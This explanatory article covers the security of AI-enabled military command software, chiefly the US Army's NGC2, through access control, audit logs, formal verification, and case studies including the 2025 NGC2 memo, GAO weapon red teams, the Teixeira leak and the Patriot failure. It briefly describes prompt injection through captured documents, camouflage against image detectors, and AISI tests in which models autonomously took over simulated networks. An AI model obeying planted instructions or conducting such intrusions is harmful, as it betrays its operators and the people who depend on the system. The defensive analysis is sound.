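# Securing AI-enabled military software with access control, audit logs and formal verification

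## The software, its secrets and its attackers

AI-enabled military software is defence software that uses machine-learning models to produce outputs that people or other programs act on. A machine-learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Armed forces use this software to spot vehicles in drone footage, suggest targets and routes, and answer officers' questions about the state of a battle.

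AI-enabled military software holds much that an enemy would like to read or alter, and engineers have three main ways of protecting it. Access control allows or refuses each request to read, change or run something. An audit log is a protected, time-ordered record of who or what took each action, and on which data. Formal verification is a machine-checked mathematical proof that a system meets its specification, the precise statement of what the system must or must never do. How useful each one is depends on how the software is built and who attacks it.

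### One system, layer by layer

Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is the US Army's new battlefield command software and network. "Command and control" is how a commander learns what is happening and directs units in response. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined NGC2 this summer, and its report *Army Modernization* (2026) divides the system into four layers.

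| Layer | What it does | Army's request for fiscal year 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Transport | Moves information between users by radio and satellite | $1,742 million |
| Infrastructure | Supplies computers and storage, with or without a cloud connection | $1,211 million |
| Data | Gives all applications one common source of data, with analytic and AI services | $140 million |
| Application | Gives soldiers their command tools, including a shared picture of enemy positions and terrain | $215 million |

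Suppose a drone photographs a treeline. A radio in the transport layer carries the picture to a computer in the infrastructure layer. The data layer stores it in a form every application can use, and a map application shows it to the brigade staff.

Machine-learning models can run at several points along that path. GAO places AI and machine-learning services in the data layer, and the Army's testers reported progress with AI in the applications after an exercise in early 2026. An image detector, which marks vehicles or people in a picture, may run on the drone or on a server that receives its images. Planning tools that propose routes or supply runs belong among the applications, as do language-model assistants, which answer typed questions using the stored data. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools. It might read a report,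 move a marker on the map and draft an order without anyone approving each step.

Transport and infrastructure account for 89% of the budget in the table. The data layer accounts for about 4%, but it brings together every user's information, so the budget is a poor guide to where a break-in would do the most damage.

The Army ended ten months of prototyping with a division-sized exercise at Fort Irwin, California, in July 2026. Major General Patrick Ellis, whose 4th Infantry Division used the prototype in the exercise, called the system "functional but not optimized", according to the Army's account on DVIDS, the US military's media service. The headquarters of I Corps, a formation above the division, comes next. The Army tentatively aims to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal year 2032.

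### What the software must keep secret

A clearance is the highest level of classified information that a person is trusted to see. In the United States the levels run from Confidential through Secret to Top Secret. A clearance alone does not give anyone the right to read a file. Under the need-to-know rule, a cleared person may see only what the task requires, so a supply officer with a Top Secret clearance may not read the file on an informant. Software can apply these rules only if the data carries a classification label, a marking that states its secrecy level and who may receive it. For example, the label on an American report may state whether British officers can receive it.

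For a long time, the easy way to follow the rules was to keep people and data apart. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, explains that early computers served one user at a time and operators could isolate each job. When several people began to share a machine, the Air Force mostly cleared all of them for the most secret file on it, so nobody had to trust the software to keep one user's data from another. Anderson already thought this arrangement too expensive and awkward for many Air Force systems.

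NGC2 raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. The Army's older command systems each served a single function, such as artillery fire, logistics or airspace, and the Army is building NGC2 to replace them with unified data across all functions. This removes the separation that the older systems provided by default. Once a supply clerk and a targeting officer draw on the same data layer, software has to decide which of them sees which record. Too much restriction also causes problems. GAO's *Defense Command and Control*, an audit of the wider effort to connect the armed services' data, describes overly restrictive classification as a significant hindrance to sharing.

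Much of this has to work on edge devices, meaning tablets, vehicle computers or drones that must keep working when cut off from the main network. NGC2's edge devices include Nett Warrior, a handheld that connects over Wi-Fi, 5G and field radio. A disconnected device cannot check a central server to see whether its user recently lost his clearance, so it has to store the access rules and some of the data itself, and the enemy may capture it.

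Before a defence system goes into use, a responsible official must also grant an authorisation to operate, the formal decision that its security risk is acceptable. The official judges the system as it stands at the time, but the Army intends to deliver NGC2 continuously and to keep adding and dropping suppliers, so the software soldiers use will soon differ from the software the official examined.

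### Four attackers

The outsider has no right to be on the network and must break in. Recent targets of AI-assisted attacks include the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK government department, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The ways in are mostly familiar. ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had* reports that the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) found that 88% of incidents at large organisations began through one of four routes: flaws in public-facing applications, phishing (messages that trick people into handing over passwords or opening harmful files), flaws in remote-access services, and misuse of valid accounts. The last route matters especially here because an outsider with a stolen password looks to the software exactly like the password's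 owner.

An insider is a person with legitimate access who misuses it. Anderson called such a person the malicious user and considered this the central unsolved problem of his day. His example was the Honeywell 6000 series operating system, whose flaws would have let a user who could write programs seize control and read anything on the machine. An insider can also do harm without exceeding his access rights, by copying files that his clearance and job allow him to open and passing them to a buyer.

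An attack can also come through a supplier or a single application. Anderson described a developer who hides a "trap door" in a program, which an accomplice later opens by typing a particular string of characters. He argued that hiring only cleared developers would not remove the risk, because someone might have planted the trap door in the underlying software. Such an attack could enter NGC2 through many suppliers, since DVIDS puts the number of contributing companies at more than 60. The Army announced on DVIDS that Anduril Industries leads the team of companies equipping the 4th Infantry Division and Lockheed Martin leads the team at the 25th. An Army security memo on the prototype raised the risk from outside applications in 2025.

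The remaining attacker manipulates a model's input and may never touch the network. A crew might paint its vehicle in a pattern that makes an image detector classify it as a civilian lorry. An enemy might also leave a document to be captured, containing instructions for the language model that will summarise it, a trick called prompt injection. Every account and password can be in order during such an attack, because the model is authorised to process the input that makes its output wrong or useful to the enemy.

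AI has also become a tool for attackers, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how well models can attack simulated networks. One of its simulated company networks, "The Last Ones", requires a 32-step attack from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the US company Anthropic, became the first to finish it in April 2026, in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version succeeded in 6 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May. Nobody defended that network. AISI then built a hardened one, Zero Energy, and planted no route through it. Two OpenAI models still solved it in every completed run, according to AISI's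 *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 of 12 for the newer model and 11 of 11 for the older. The newer model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). However, AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team watched the network, and a set-up error let the models reach internal services that they should have had to break into first. Peter Haigh of the NCSC, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation.

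The accidental head start matters less for battlefield software, because a captured tablet could give an enemy much the same position. Defenders also cannot rely on the safeguards that AI companies build into their products, because an enemy can run a freely downloadable model on his own computers. According to the news site The Decoder, such models matched the closed models of four to five months earlier on AISI's shorter cyber tasks. AISI adds that this gap does not predict whether downloadable models will repeat the most recent jumps. Defenders can benefit from AI models too. In a two-week trial, AISI staff used the same class of models to find and fix several real faults in a test copy of their own research platform.

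### The reference monitor

Operating systems in 1972 ran with full privilege, so any part of them could reach any part of memory, and a mistake anywhere could expose everything. They had 100,000 instructions or more, too many for anyone to check. To defend against malicious users, Anderson proposed moving the security decision into one small component, the reference monitor. This idea became the standard way of thinking about protection in high-security systems.

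Every time a running program tries to use data, another program or a device, the monitor checks the request against a record of what the program's user may do, then allows or refuses it. The record distinguishes between kinds of use, so permission to read a file does not include permission to change it. A program gets only the rights of the person it runs for, and Anderson insisted that this apply even to the operating system's own services when they act for a user. He set three conditions for the monitor.

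The monitor must check every access, because one unguarded path is enough to defeat it. If a map application goes through the monitor to open a file but a reporting tool reads the same disk directly, an attacker will use the reporting tool. Access control rules about clearances, labels and tasks determine which requests to allow, and checking every access ensures that the rules apply to all requests. In a system like NGC2, the natural place for the check is the data layer, because all applications get their information through it. Relying on each of 60 companies to write its own check correctly would be much weaker.

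The monitor must also resist tampering, because an attacker who can edit its code or access rules needs no other flaw to get past it. Hardware provides some of the protection and the operating system provides some, above all through a microkernel, a minimal operating system core that keeps all other programs apart. Engineers can use formal verification to prove that a particular microkernel never lets a program write to another's memory without permission.

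Finally, the monitor must be small enough for people to analyse and test it completely, which Anderson equated with being able to prove it correct. Formal verification addresses this condition most directly. Because a proof needs a definition of "secure" to check against, he asked designers to begin with a formal model of what the word means for their system, covering who uses it, what they share and what threat they face. If the model is wrong, the proof doesn't show that the system is secure.

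Large neural networks are far too big to meet the size condition. A language model may contain many billions of learned numbers, and nobody can yet prove much about what it will do with an arbitrary input. So a model should not decide whether a user may see a document, however often it is right in tests. The monitor can check the model's requests as it would any other program's.

Even a perfect monitor cannot detect a user's purpose. An intelligence analyst with the right clearance and a real need to know might open forty reports on Monday to write a briefing and forty more on Tuesday to sell them. The two sets of requests look alike, so the monitor has to allow both. It also has to allow requests from an outsider who has the analyst's password and asks only for what the analyst may see. An audit log cannot stop the theft either, but it lets an investigator notice that no briefing followed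 Tuesday's reading, work out which reports were taken and tie them to an account. The log needs the same protection from tampering as the monitor, since anyone who can edit it can delete the record of the theft. If it also records which inputs each model received before producing an output, an investigator can trace a false target report back to the picture or document that caused it.

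## Four failures in defence systems and what was missing

### The Army's memo on NGC2

In September 2025 the NGC2 prototype had neither a working reference monitor nor an audit log. "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing," wrote Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology chief who had to rule on the prototype's security, in an internal memo dated 5 September. He added that the Army could not verify that the software was secure, evidently meaning ordinary security checks rather than mathematical proof. The news site Breaking Defense reported the memo almost four weeks later.

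Stone (2025), in *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'*, a Reuters report on the same memo, writes that anyone with an account could open every application and all the data, regardless of clearance or need. The prototype checked users when they logged in but did not restrict what they could open afterwards. An outsider who stole a supply clerk's password would also have gained access to the targeting officer's files. In the Army's older single-purpose systems, that password would have opened only supply records.

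Chiulli also found that the platform kept no record of what users did. He judged the chance of an enemy gaining "persistent undetectable access" high enough that the Army should treat the system as "very high risk". Stone mentions no case of anyone misusing the prototype, but without a log the Army had little chance of noticing misuse.

The platform was also already hosting applications from outside suppliers that had never gone through an Army security assessment. One had 25 high-severity flaws in its code. Three others, still under review, each had more than 200 flaws awaiting assessment. Scanning tools flag anything that resembles a known mistake, and many flags turn out to be harmless, so the Army didn't yet know how many of these were dangerous. Because every user had rights to everything on the platform, so did any application running on a user's behalf, and one compromised application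 could probably have exposed it all.

In *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*, Pomerleau quotes Chiulli blaming "a rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight". Anduril had won the $100 million prototype contract only months earlier, with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller firms as partners, and it boasted of a working prototype in a battlefield test eight weeks after the award. At Fort Carson, Colorado, soldiers fired 26 live howitzer missions with the new software, and the company's website contrasted them with a crew on the old equipment that struggled with delays. A demonstration like that does not reveal missing access control. If anything, a prototype that shows all data to every user performs better in one, because no soldier is denied access.

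Anduril replied that it had already dealt with the concerns in the normal course of development and that the memo was "an outdated snapshot". A Palantir spokesperson said, "No vulnerabilities were found in the Palantir platform." That statement and Chiulli's finding can both be true, because a vulnerability usually means a flaw in the code, and a platform with flawless code will still show everything to everyone if nobody sets the permissions.

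Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, presented the memo as evidence that the security process was working. In a statement quoted by Collins (2025) in *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks*, he said the process let the Army quickly identify the problems and help the supplier reduce them. He told Reuters that engineers had fixed many issues within days or weeks and that he thought only one application still had vulnerabilities. His defence has some merit, since the memo appeared while NGC2 was still a prototype with two divisions. But his claim about the remaining application concerns flaws in code, and neither he nor Anduril explained, in the replies that Reuters printed, how the prototype now controlled who could open which record.

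By the summer of 2026, the Army had a routine for checking the more than 40 applications on its platform, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future*. Joe Welch, who oversees the modernisation of the Army's command systems, said that every application now goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before it enters the operational environment. Security teams continue to scan it after that. Army leaders said they had kept out vendors who could not meet the security requirements. Major General Ellis defended continuous scanning by saying that taking a finished platform apart to check it at the end "would take forever".

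The most concrete sign of change is an incident during recent testing, which Lieutenant Colonel Ruben Rangel described to Axios. Monitoring tools detected unusual behaviour in one application and automatically quarantined it while investigators worked out whether an attacker had compromised it. The Army could not have done this with the platform that Chiulli described, so it must have gained a way to monitor applications since then. Axios does not report the outcome of the investigation, so the alarm may have been false. Public accounts of the 2026 system also contain little about whether it records which user opened which document, which is a separate task from monitoring applications.

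They say little about access control either. The one change officials described concerns logging in. An earlier version of the tablet software made soldiers type long passwords repeatedly, in combat gloves, inside moving vehicles. Commanders pushed the vendors to let them log in once, with further security controls running in the background. This change covers how the system identifies a user, but not what that user may read afterwards. It also makes it more dangerous if the enemy captures a tablet that is already logged in.

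No independent retest of Chiulli's findings has become public. Army Cyber Command assessed the platform's defences during the past year's tests and passed its findings to the developers, but it is part of the Army and has published no results. In May 2026 the 4th Infantry Division used the system under cyber and electronic attack modelled on real threats, according to the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026), which does not report how far the attackers got. After the July exercise, officials discussed other kinds of shortcomings, which DefenseScoop's *'Ready, but not done'* (2026) lists as overheating hardware, unreliable connections and applications that did not show soldiers all the data they needed. Stricter access control could make the last problem more common.

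The Army is sending NGC2 to more units. In June 2026 it chose Anduril, still in partnership with Palantir, to lead the common data layer for all of them. III Armored Corps is now receiving the transport and infrastructure layers, and I Corps is due to get all four layers, with software deliveries starting in October, according to DefenseScoop's *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities* (2026). Chiulli's complaints about access concerned data and applications, layers that III Armored Corps does not have yet, so I Corps will be the first new unit to depend on whatever replaced the open access of 2025. Suppliers and officials also expect these units to adopt the system faster than the two test divisions did. One leader quoted in the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* said the biggest risk to national security was "not moving fast enough".

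### Red teams against weapon systems, 2012 to 2017

Stone observed that the memo would help critics who think Silicon Valley's habits are unsuited to military equipment. But haste cannot be the whole explanation, because testers had found similar weaknesses in conventional weapon programmes years before. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) drew on reports from red teams, specialists who attack a system to find its weaknesses. They had tested aircraft, ships, missiles and other major systems for the Department of Defense between 2012 and 2017. Nearly every major programme that went through operational testing in those years had a flaw that an enemy could have used to disrupt its mission.

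The attacks were quick and mostly crude. One team of two people got into a weapon system within an hour and had full control of it within a day. Another guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. A Department test official told GAO that such timings mean little because a determined enemy can spend months on a password, but GAO kept the example to show how easily the team got in. Several programmes had installed commercial or open-source software without changing the default password, so the testers looked it up on the internet. One team made a message appear telling operators to insert two quarters to continue. Another took over the operators' terminals, watched their screens live and could manipulate the system.

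The most instructive case involved a system that used role-based access control, in which permissions belong to roles and people gain them by holding a role. The system sent messages between its own components unencrypted, so an ordinary user could read an administrator's name and password in transit and log in as the administrator. The access rules would then correctly let him do whatever an administrator may do. Stricter roles would not have helped, because the fault was in the unencrypted messages, and someone reviewing only the list of roles would have missed it.

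Detection often failed even though the equipment worked. In several tests, the system logs recorded the red team's activity, but the operators never looked at them. One system had no written procedure for reviewing its logs. In another, the intrusion detector, a program that watches for suspicious activity, correctly spotted the attackers, but it always showed "red" and operators had long since stopped paying attention. One team rebooted a system to imitate an attack that knocks it out of service, and the operators suspected nothing because unexplained crashes were normal for that system. A team that was deliberately noisy still went unnoticed, and one operated undetected for several weeks until the test ended.

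Noticing the attack did not always help. In one test, operators saw the intrusion and took steps to block it, but the test team easily got around those steps. In another, the crew needed outside help to restore the system. An audit log is therefore useful only if the person reading it can also cut the attacker off.

The programme offices already knew about some of the weaknesses. In one case they had corrected just 1 of 20 flaws from an earlier assessment, and the red team used the same flaws to take control again. Officials there said they had worked out a solution that for some reason had not been put in place, and blamed the contractor. Part of the delay is inherent in weapons, because a faulty update to an aircraft or a missile could kill people. Officials on one programme said they were supposed to install security patches within 21 days of release, but fully testing a patch on such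 a complex system could take months.

Many programme officials told GAO that their systems were secure, including some whose systems had never undergone a cyber assessment. When asked for evidence, officials at one agency provided a list of installed security controls but no test results. Others dismissed the tests as unrealistic because the red teams had received design information that an enemy would lack. Test organisations and officials from the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence agency, replied that a real enemy has more time and money than a red team, and that giving testers a head start helps them imitate one. The testers' case looks stronger, because one team had only 41 hours with its system and the teams generally used basic to moderate techniques. Their results are therefore more likely to understate the problem than to exaggerate it.

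GAO kept its report unclassified by not naming any weapons, so outsiders cannot check which systems failed or whether engineers repaired them before delivery. Some systems did better than others. One kept out remote attackers, but not insiders or people who could get physically close to it. Because each example comes from a single system, the argument rests on the pattern across programmes.

The Department had begun to change its approach in 2014, and by 2018 it had extended its cyber policies to weapons and was running more long-term assessments. But it was struggling to hire and keep the specialists it needed for this work, and programmes had trouble sharing information about flaws with one another. GAO made no recommendations in this first report on the subject. The Department gave technical comments on the draft, according to the reporter Lygaas. In 2025, seven years after GAO described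 role-based access and logging as ordinary protections, the Army's newest command system entered its first trials with neither control working.

### The Teixeira leak

Jack Teixeira, a 21-year-old airman, helped to keep the computer network running at the 102nd Intelligence Wing, an Air National Guard unit on Cape Cod, Massachusetts. His job gave him a Top Secret clearance and an account, which he used to read intelligence reports, including reports on Russia's war in Ukraine. He shared secret material with other users of Discord, an online chat service. Federal agents arrested him in April 2023. He changed his plea to guilty in March 2024, and a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison that November.

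The Air Force's inspector general reported in December 2023 on how the unit had let this happen. CBS News' *Air Force watchdog finds alleged Pentagon leaker Jack Teixeira's unit "failed"* reports that people in the unit did not respond properly to at least four separate security incidents. The investigators held Teixeira alone responsible for the leak but concluded that members of the unit had "enabled" it by failing to supervise his access to classified information. According to the Air Force, as reported by Stars and Stripes (2023), colleagues knew that he was seeking out intelligence, but investigators found no evidence that his supervisors knew he was passing it on.

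The warning signs concerned what he read on a military network, in breach of the need-to-know rule. A technician seldom needs to read reports about Ukraine to keep a network working. The unit relied on colleagues and supervisors to enforce the rule, and when they failed to, nothing else stopped him. Access control based on his job could have refused him most of the reports on the first day. However, people who maintain a network often have technical privileges that let them bypass its rules, so restrictions on ordinary users may not stop them.

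An audit log could have shown Teixeira, a technician, opening one intelligence report after another, and software can compare such a list with a job description. The log would not have recorded what he posted on Discord, which ran outside the military network. But his colleagues had noticed his reading without any software, and the same supervisors might have responded to an alert in the same way. The alert would have needed to reach someone outside the unit with the authority to suspend his account. According to the inspector general's report, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF Report Faults Lax Security Culture in Unit of Airman*, proper action would have shortened the disclosures by several months.

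MPR News' *The Air National Guard disciplines 15 members in wake of Discord intel leak* (2023) reports disciplinary action against 15 service members, from sergeants to colonels, for dereliction of duty. Colonel Sean Riley lost command of the wing. Colonel Enrique Dovalo, who led its intelligence group, received an administrative penalty over the unit's culture and compliance with standards. The Air Force took the group off its intelligence mission and gave the work to other units, where it remained that December. These measures probably made other commanders more alert, but they do not change what a curious technician can see on the network.

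### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. The Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure* reports that it killed 28 soldiers and wounded 97, and that the Patriot missile battery protecting the air base did not fire. The battery's computer was not keeping time correctly, and formal verification is meant to rule out errors of this sort. Access control and protection against intruders would have made no difference, because nobody attacked the software.

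GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) explains the fault. When the Patriot's radar detects something that looks like a Scud, the computer predicts where it should be a moment later and looks only in that part of the sky, called the range gate. If the object appears inside the gate, the system treats it as a Scud and can engage it; otherwise, the system stops following it. The prediction depends on the missile's speed and the time, so an error in the time puts the gate in the wrong place.

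The computer correctly counted time as a whole number of tenths of a second. To use the count in a prediction, it had to convert it into seconds, in effect by multiplying by 0.1. In binary, 0.1 has endlessly repeating digits, as one third does in decimal, and the computer's registers, where it did arithmetic, held only 24 bits. GAO's figures match a value cut off after 23 binary places, presumably because one bit held the sign. The stored number was then about 0.0999999046, so the converted time fell behind by about 0.000000095 seconds, or roughly a ten-millionth of a second, with each tick of the clock.

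After 100 hours the clock had ticked 100 × 60 × 60 × 10 = 3,600,000 times. Multiplying by the loss per tick gives an error of about 0.34 seconds. A Scud flies at around five times the speed of sound, so it travels roughly half a kilometre in that time. GAO's table shows how the error grew.

| Hours since start | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
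| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The distances correspond to a missile moving at roughly 2,000 metres a second. Patriot officials said that the system would lose a Scud once the gate had shifted by half its width, which happened after about 20 hours of running. The Dhahran battery had been running for more than 100 hours, so its gate had shifted about five times that far.

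The error had done little harm before because the Patriot's designers expected short operating periods and slower targets. They built it for Europe, where crews would move it often to avoid detection, run it for only a few hours in one place, and face Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about twice the speed of sound. In Saudi Arabia and Israel, batteries stayed in fixed positions for long periods and faced much faster targets. The Army's Patriot project office modified the software six times during the conflict to adapt it, but the version running at Dhahran still had the timing error.

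On 11 February, two weeks before the strike, the Army's Patriot project office received Israeli data showing that the gate had shifted by 20 percent after 8 hours. The data, which exposed the fault, came from recorders that Israeli commanders had attached to their batteries. The Patriot had no built-in recorder, and American commanders had decided against portable ones because they feared causing an unexpected shutdown.

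Army officials confirmed the loss of accuracy and wrote a correction, released on 16 February. They considered the Israeli case untypical, though, and assumed that other crews did not run their systems for 8 hours or more at a time. They never used the data to work out when the system would stop being able to track a Scud, although a simple extrapolation gives the 20-hour figure. On 21 February the office sent Patriot users a message warning that "very long run times" could shift the gate and promising the new software, but it did not specify how long was too long. The Dhahran battery must have started its final run on about that day, or slightly earlier.

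The corrected software arrived in Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the strike. Army officials blamed the ten-day delay on the difficulty of arranging air and ground transport in wartime. Even without the new software, the crew could have kept the gate close to its target by restarting the computer every few hours, which takes 60 to 90 seconds and resets the clock to zero. If the message of 21 February had told crews how many hours they could run the system before restarting it, the battery would very probably have been able to track the Scud.

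After the war, the Army ran an endurance test to make sure long running times caused no other faults, and Patriot officials said they would keep re-examining the system's calculations. GAO checked the correction by repeating the key calculations itself.

Formal verification would have caught the error only if the specification had covered long enough runs. Suppose it had required the gate to stay within a given distance of its target during any run of up to four hours. The clock error would have been harmless within that limit, so the proof would have succeeded and the battery would still have failed at Dhahran. With a limit of 100 hours, or no limit, the proof would have failed, and engineers could have traced the failure to the clock. Even a four-hour proof would have given the Army a written limit, which it lacked, but crews and commanders would still have had to read it and act on it.

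The table sets the missing protection in each case against what it could have achieved.

| Case | Missing protection | Would it have sufficed? |
|---|---|---|
| NGC2 prototype, 2025 | Access control by clearance and need to know, an audit log, and security assessment of outside applications | Largely, for the open access. Rules enforced in the data layer would have stopped users reading beyond their clearance and task, and a log would have helped to trace misuse of permitted access. Assessment would have found some of the flaws in the applications. |
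| Weapon systems in tests, 2012–2017 | Strong passwords, encrypted internal messages, repair of known flaws, and people assigned to read logs | Only in part. Many systems had access rules or logs already. Better upkeep would have stopped the easy attacks, but red teams had too little time to find the harder ones. |
| Teixeira leak, 2023 | Enforcement of need to know for technical staff, and alerts to someone outside the unit | Probably enough to limit the damage. He could still have leaked whatever his job let him read. |
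| Patriot at Dhahran, 1991 | Proof or testing of the timing code over long runs, and recorders on American batteries | Yes, if the specification or test had covered runs of 100 hours. With the designers' assumption of a few hours, no. |

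## Access control by role, clearance and label

The 2025 NGC2 prototype checked users at login and then let them open everything, but most of the work of access control comes after login.

### One request, from login to decision

Suppose an intelligence captain at a brigade headquarters wants to read a report on an enemy rocket battery. She needs an identity in the system, a directory entry that belongs only to her and lists her unit, job and clearance. The system then authenticates her, which means checking that the person holding the tablet is the owner of that entry, usually by a password, smart card or fingerprint. If the check succeeds, the tablet opens a session, and the programs she starts during it run under her identity.

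When a user taps a report, the map application sends a request naming the user's session, the operation (reading) and the object (the report). The policy decision point looks up the rules for that report and the facts they depend on, such as the user's clearance and the report's classification label, and returns a yes or a no. The policy enforcement point, which stands between the applications and the stored data, then hands over the report or refuses. Separating the decision from its enforcement lets an army keep one set of rules and enforce it in many places, including on the tablet. Together, the two components form the reference monitor, so Anderson's conditions apply to both.

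Access control by role, clearance or label depends on the login correctly identifying the user. Sandhu (1993), in *Lattice-Based Access Control Models*, notes that access control models assume correct authentication and cover only what happens afterward. He also says each account should belong to exactly one person, because otherwise no one can be held accountable for what is done with it. He blames shared accounts on systems that make it awkward to share data properly. A vehicle crew that logs in once in the morning and passes the tablet around has the same accountability problem.

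### Roles

Role-based access control assigns permissions to job roles and people to those roles. *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control* (Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues, 2001) gave the formal definition that most later work uses. According to NIST, the US standards agency, the model became an American national standard, INCITS 359, in 2004. Its core has four sets and two relations.

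| Element | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| USERS | People | The captain |
| ROLES | Jobs | Intelligence analyst, supply clerk |
| PRMS | Permissions, each an operation on an object | (read, rocket battery report) |
| SESSIONS | Logins, each with one user and some active roles | The captain's login this morning |
| UA ⊆ USERS × ROLES | User assignment: who holds which role | (captain, intelligence analyst) |
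| PA ⊆ PRMS × ROLES | Permission assignment: which role carries which permission | ((read, rocket battery report), intelligence analyst) |

A role can be active in a session only if UA pairs it with the session's user. The system grants a request to perform operation *op* on object *ob* in session *s* if and only if

there is a role *r* such that *r* is active in *s* and ((*op*, *ob*), *r*) ∈ PA.

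The captain's request passes because the "intelligence analyst" role is active in her session and includes permission to read the report. The supply clerk's request fails because none of his roles includes that permission.

Roles mainly simplify administration. If 300 soldiers need the same 40 permissions, an administrator has to maintain 12,000 entries without roles. With one role, the administrator maintains 300 entries in UA and 40 in PA. When a soldier moves to another post, the administrator removes one role and adds another, which suits an army that rotates its people every few years. Roles also help limit damage from mistakes, because a user can log in with only the roles a task needs and activate others later.

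In *Role-Based Access Controls*, Ferraiolo and Kuhn (1992) first proposed controlling access by role for companies and civilian agencies, though they listed "target analyst" among the roles found in tactical military systems. They cared less about who could read a file than about what each person could do with it. In their banking example, a teller records deposits and an accounting supervisor corrects errors. Both need to read and write the same fields in the same files, so read and write permissions cannot separate their duties. Instead, each role is allowed to run a different program. A brigade has the same problem when one soldier may propose a target, another may approve it, and both actions change the same record.

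Roles can also inherit from one another. In a role hierarchy, written r₁ ≥ r₂, the senior role r₁ has every permission of the junior role r₂, and everyone who holds r₁ also counts as a member of r₂. For example, "chief of intelligence" might inherit from "intelligence analyst", which inherits from "brigade staff", so permission to see the common map only has to be granted once, to "brigade staff". Copying the chain of command into the role hierarchy is tempting but dangerous for a military user. A general whose role inherits from every role below him can open everything his division holds, so his account becomes the most useful one for an attacker to steal.

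Separation of duty prevents one person from completing a sensitive task alone. The static version is defined by a pair (R, n), where R is a set of roles and nobody may hold n or more of them. With R = {target nominator, target approver} and n = 2, no officer can hold both roles. This rule is too rigid for a small headquarters where the same three officers cover every night shift. The dynamic version lets an officer hold both roles but not activate both in the same session.

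The dynamic version has a gap. The text of the 2001 proposal describes limits on roles "within or across a user's sessions", but its formal definition tests each session separately. An officer could nominate a target in one session on his tablet and approve it in another on his laptop without violating the definition. Ferraiolo and Kuhn's older formulation is better for targets because it avoids this problem. In their example, one person may hold both roles in a payment system but may not authorise a payment that he initiated, and the software has to check the user's identity as well as the role.

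### Clearances and labels

Role checks alone cannot keep information at its proper classification level. Suppose the captain's role lets her read Top Secret reports from an informant and edit the brigade map, which everyone with a Secret clearance can see. Both permissions are reasonable. But if she copies a line from a report onto the map, or a malicious program in her session does, the role check allows both the read and the write, even though together they expose the informant.

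Military rules attach a label to everything. As Sandhu describes, a label has a level and a set of categories, such as project names. One label dominates another if its level is at least as high and its categories include all of the other's. For example, (Top Secret, {A}) dominates (Secret, {A}), but neither (Top Secret, {A}) nor (Secret, {B}) dominates the other, so labels can express part of the need-to-know rule. When a program combines data with two labels, the result takes the higher level and all the categories of both.

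Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, began the mathematical treatment of this policy. In the form that became standard, a program runs with a label L(s) no higher than its user's clearance, an object has a label L(o), and two rules apply:

- Read: *s* may read *o* only if L(s) dominates L(o).
- Write: *s* may write to *o* only if L(o) dominates L(s).

A program may thus read at or below its own level and write at or above it. The write rule protects the informant. Suppose information passes from a report A through a program P to a map B. P read A, so L(P) dominates L(A). P wrote to B, so L(B) dominates L(P). L(B) therefore dominates L(A), and the same argument covers a chain of any length, so information can move only upwards. The argument does not depend on what P does, so it holds even if a spy wrote P.

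Taken literally, the write rule forbids a general with a Top Secret clearance to send a Secret order to his troops. The usual solution, which Sandhu describes, is to let a person log in below his clearance. The general opens a Secret session, in which his programs can't read anything Top Secret and so can't leak it. He could still type Top Secret information from memory, and the only safeguard against that is the trust that earned him the clearance.

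In practice, these rules also need exceptions. An intelligence staff often takes a Top Secret report, removes whatever would reveal the source and issues the rest as Secret. Sandhu notes that systems typically handle this "sanitising" outside the normal scheme, through a process with special permission to move data down. Much of the remaining risk comes from that process. His paper also says such rules cannot control covert channels, which are indirect signals such as a program making the processor busy or idle in a pattern that another program can time.

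McLean (1987) raised a more basic objection to the model. His hypothetical System Z responds to any request by lowering every label to the bottom level and then granting the request. Each resulting state obeys both rules, since a program at the lowest level is reading and writing data at the lowest level. Some defenders replied that the model implicitly forbids changing labels while data is in use. McLean answered that the published model contains no such principle and that one of its own worked-out rules violates it. A system therefore needs rules for changing a label that are at least as strict as those for reading the data.

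The write rule also lets a program with a low label write to a file with a higher one. Under the secrecy rules alone, a private's infected tablet could overwrite a Top Secret target list it cannot read. Sandhu gives the example of a missile's target coordinates, where secrecy keeps the enemy from learning them and integrity keeps the enemy from changing them. Purdue University's lecture *Integrity* points out that a person must read a secret to leak it but needs only write access to plant bad data.

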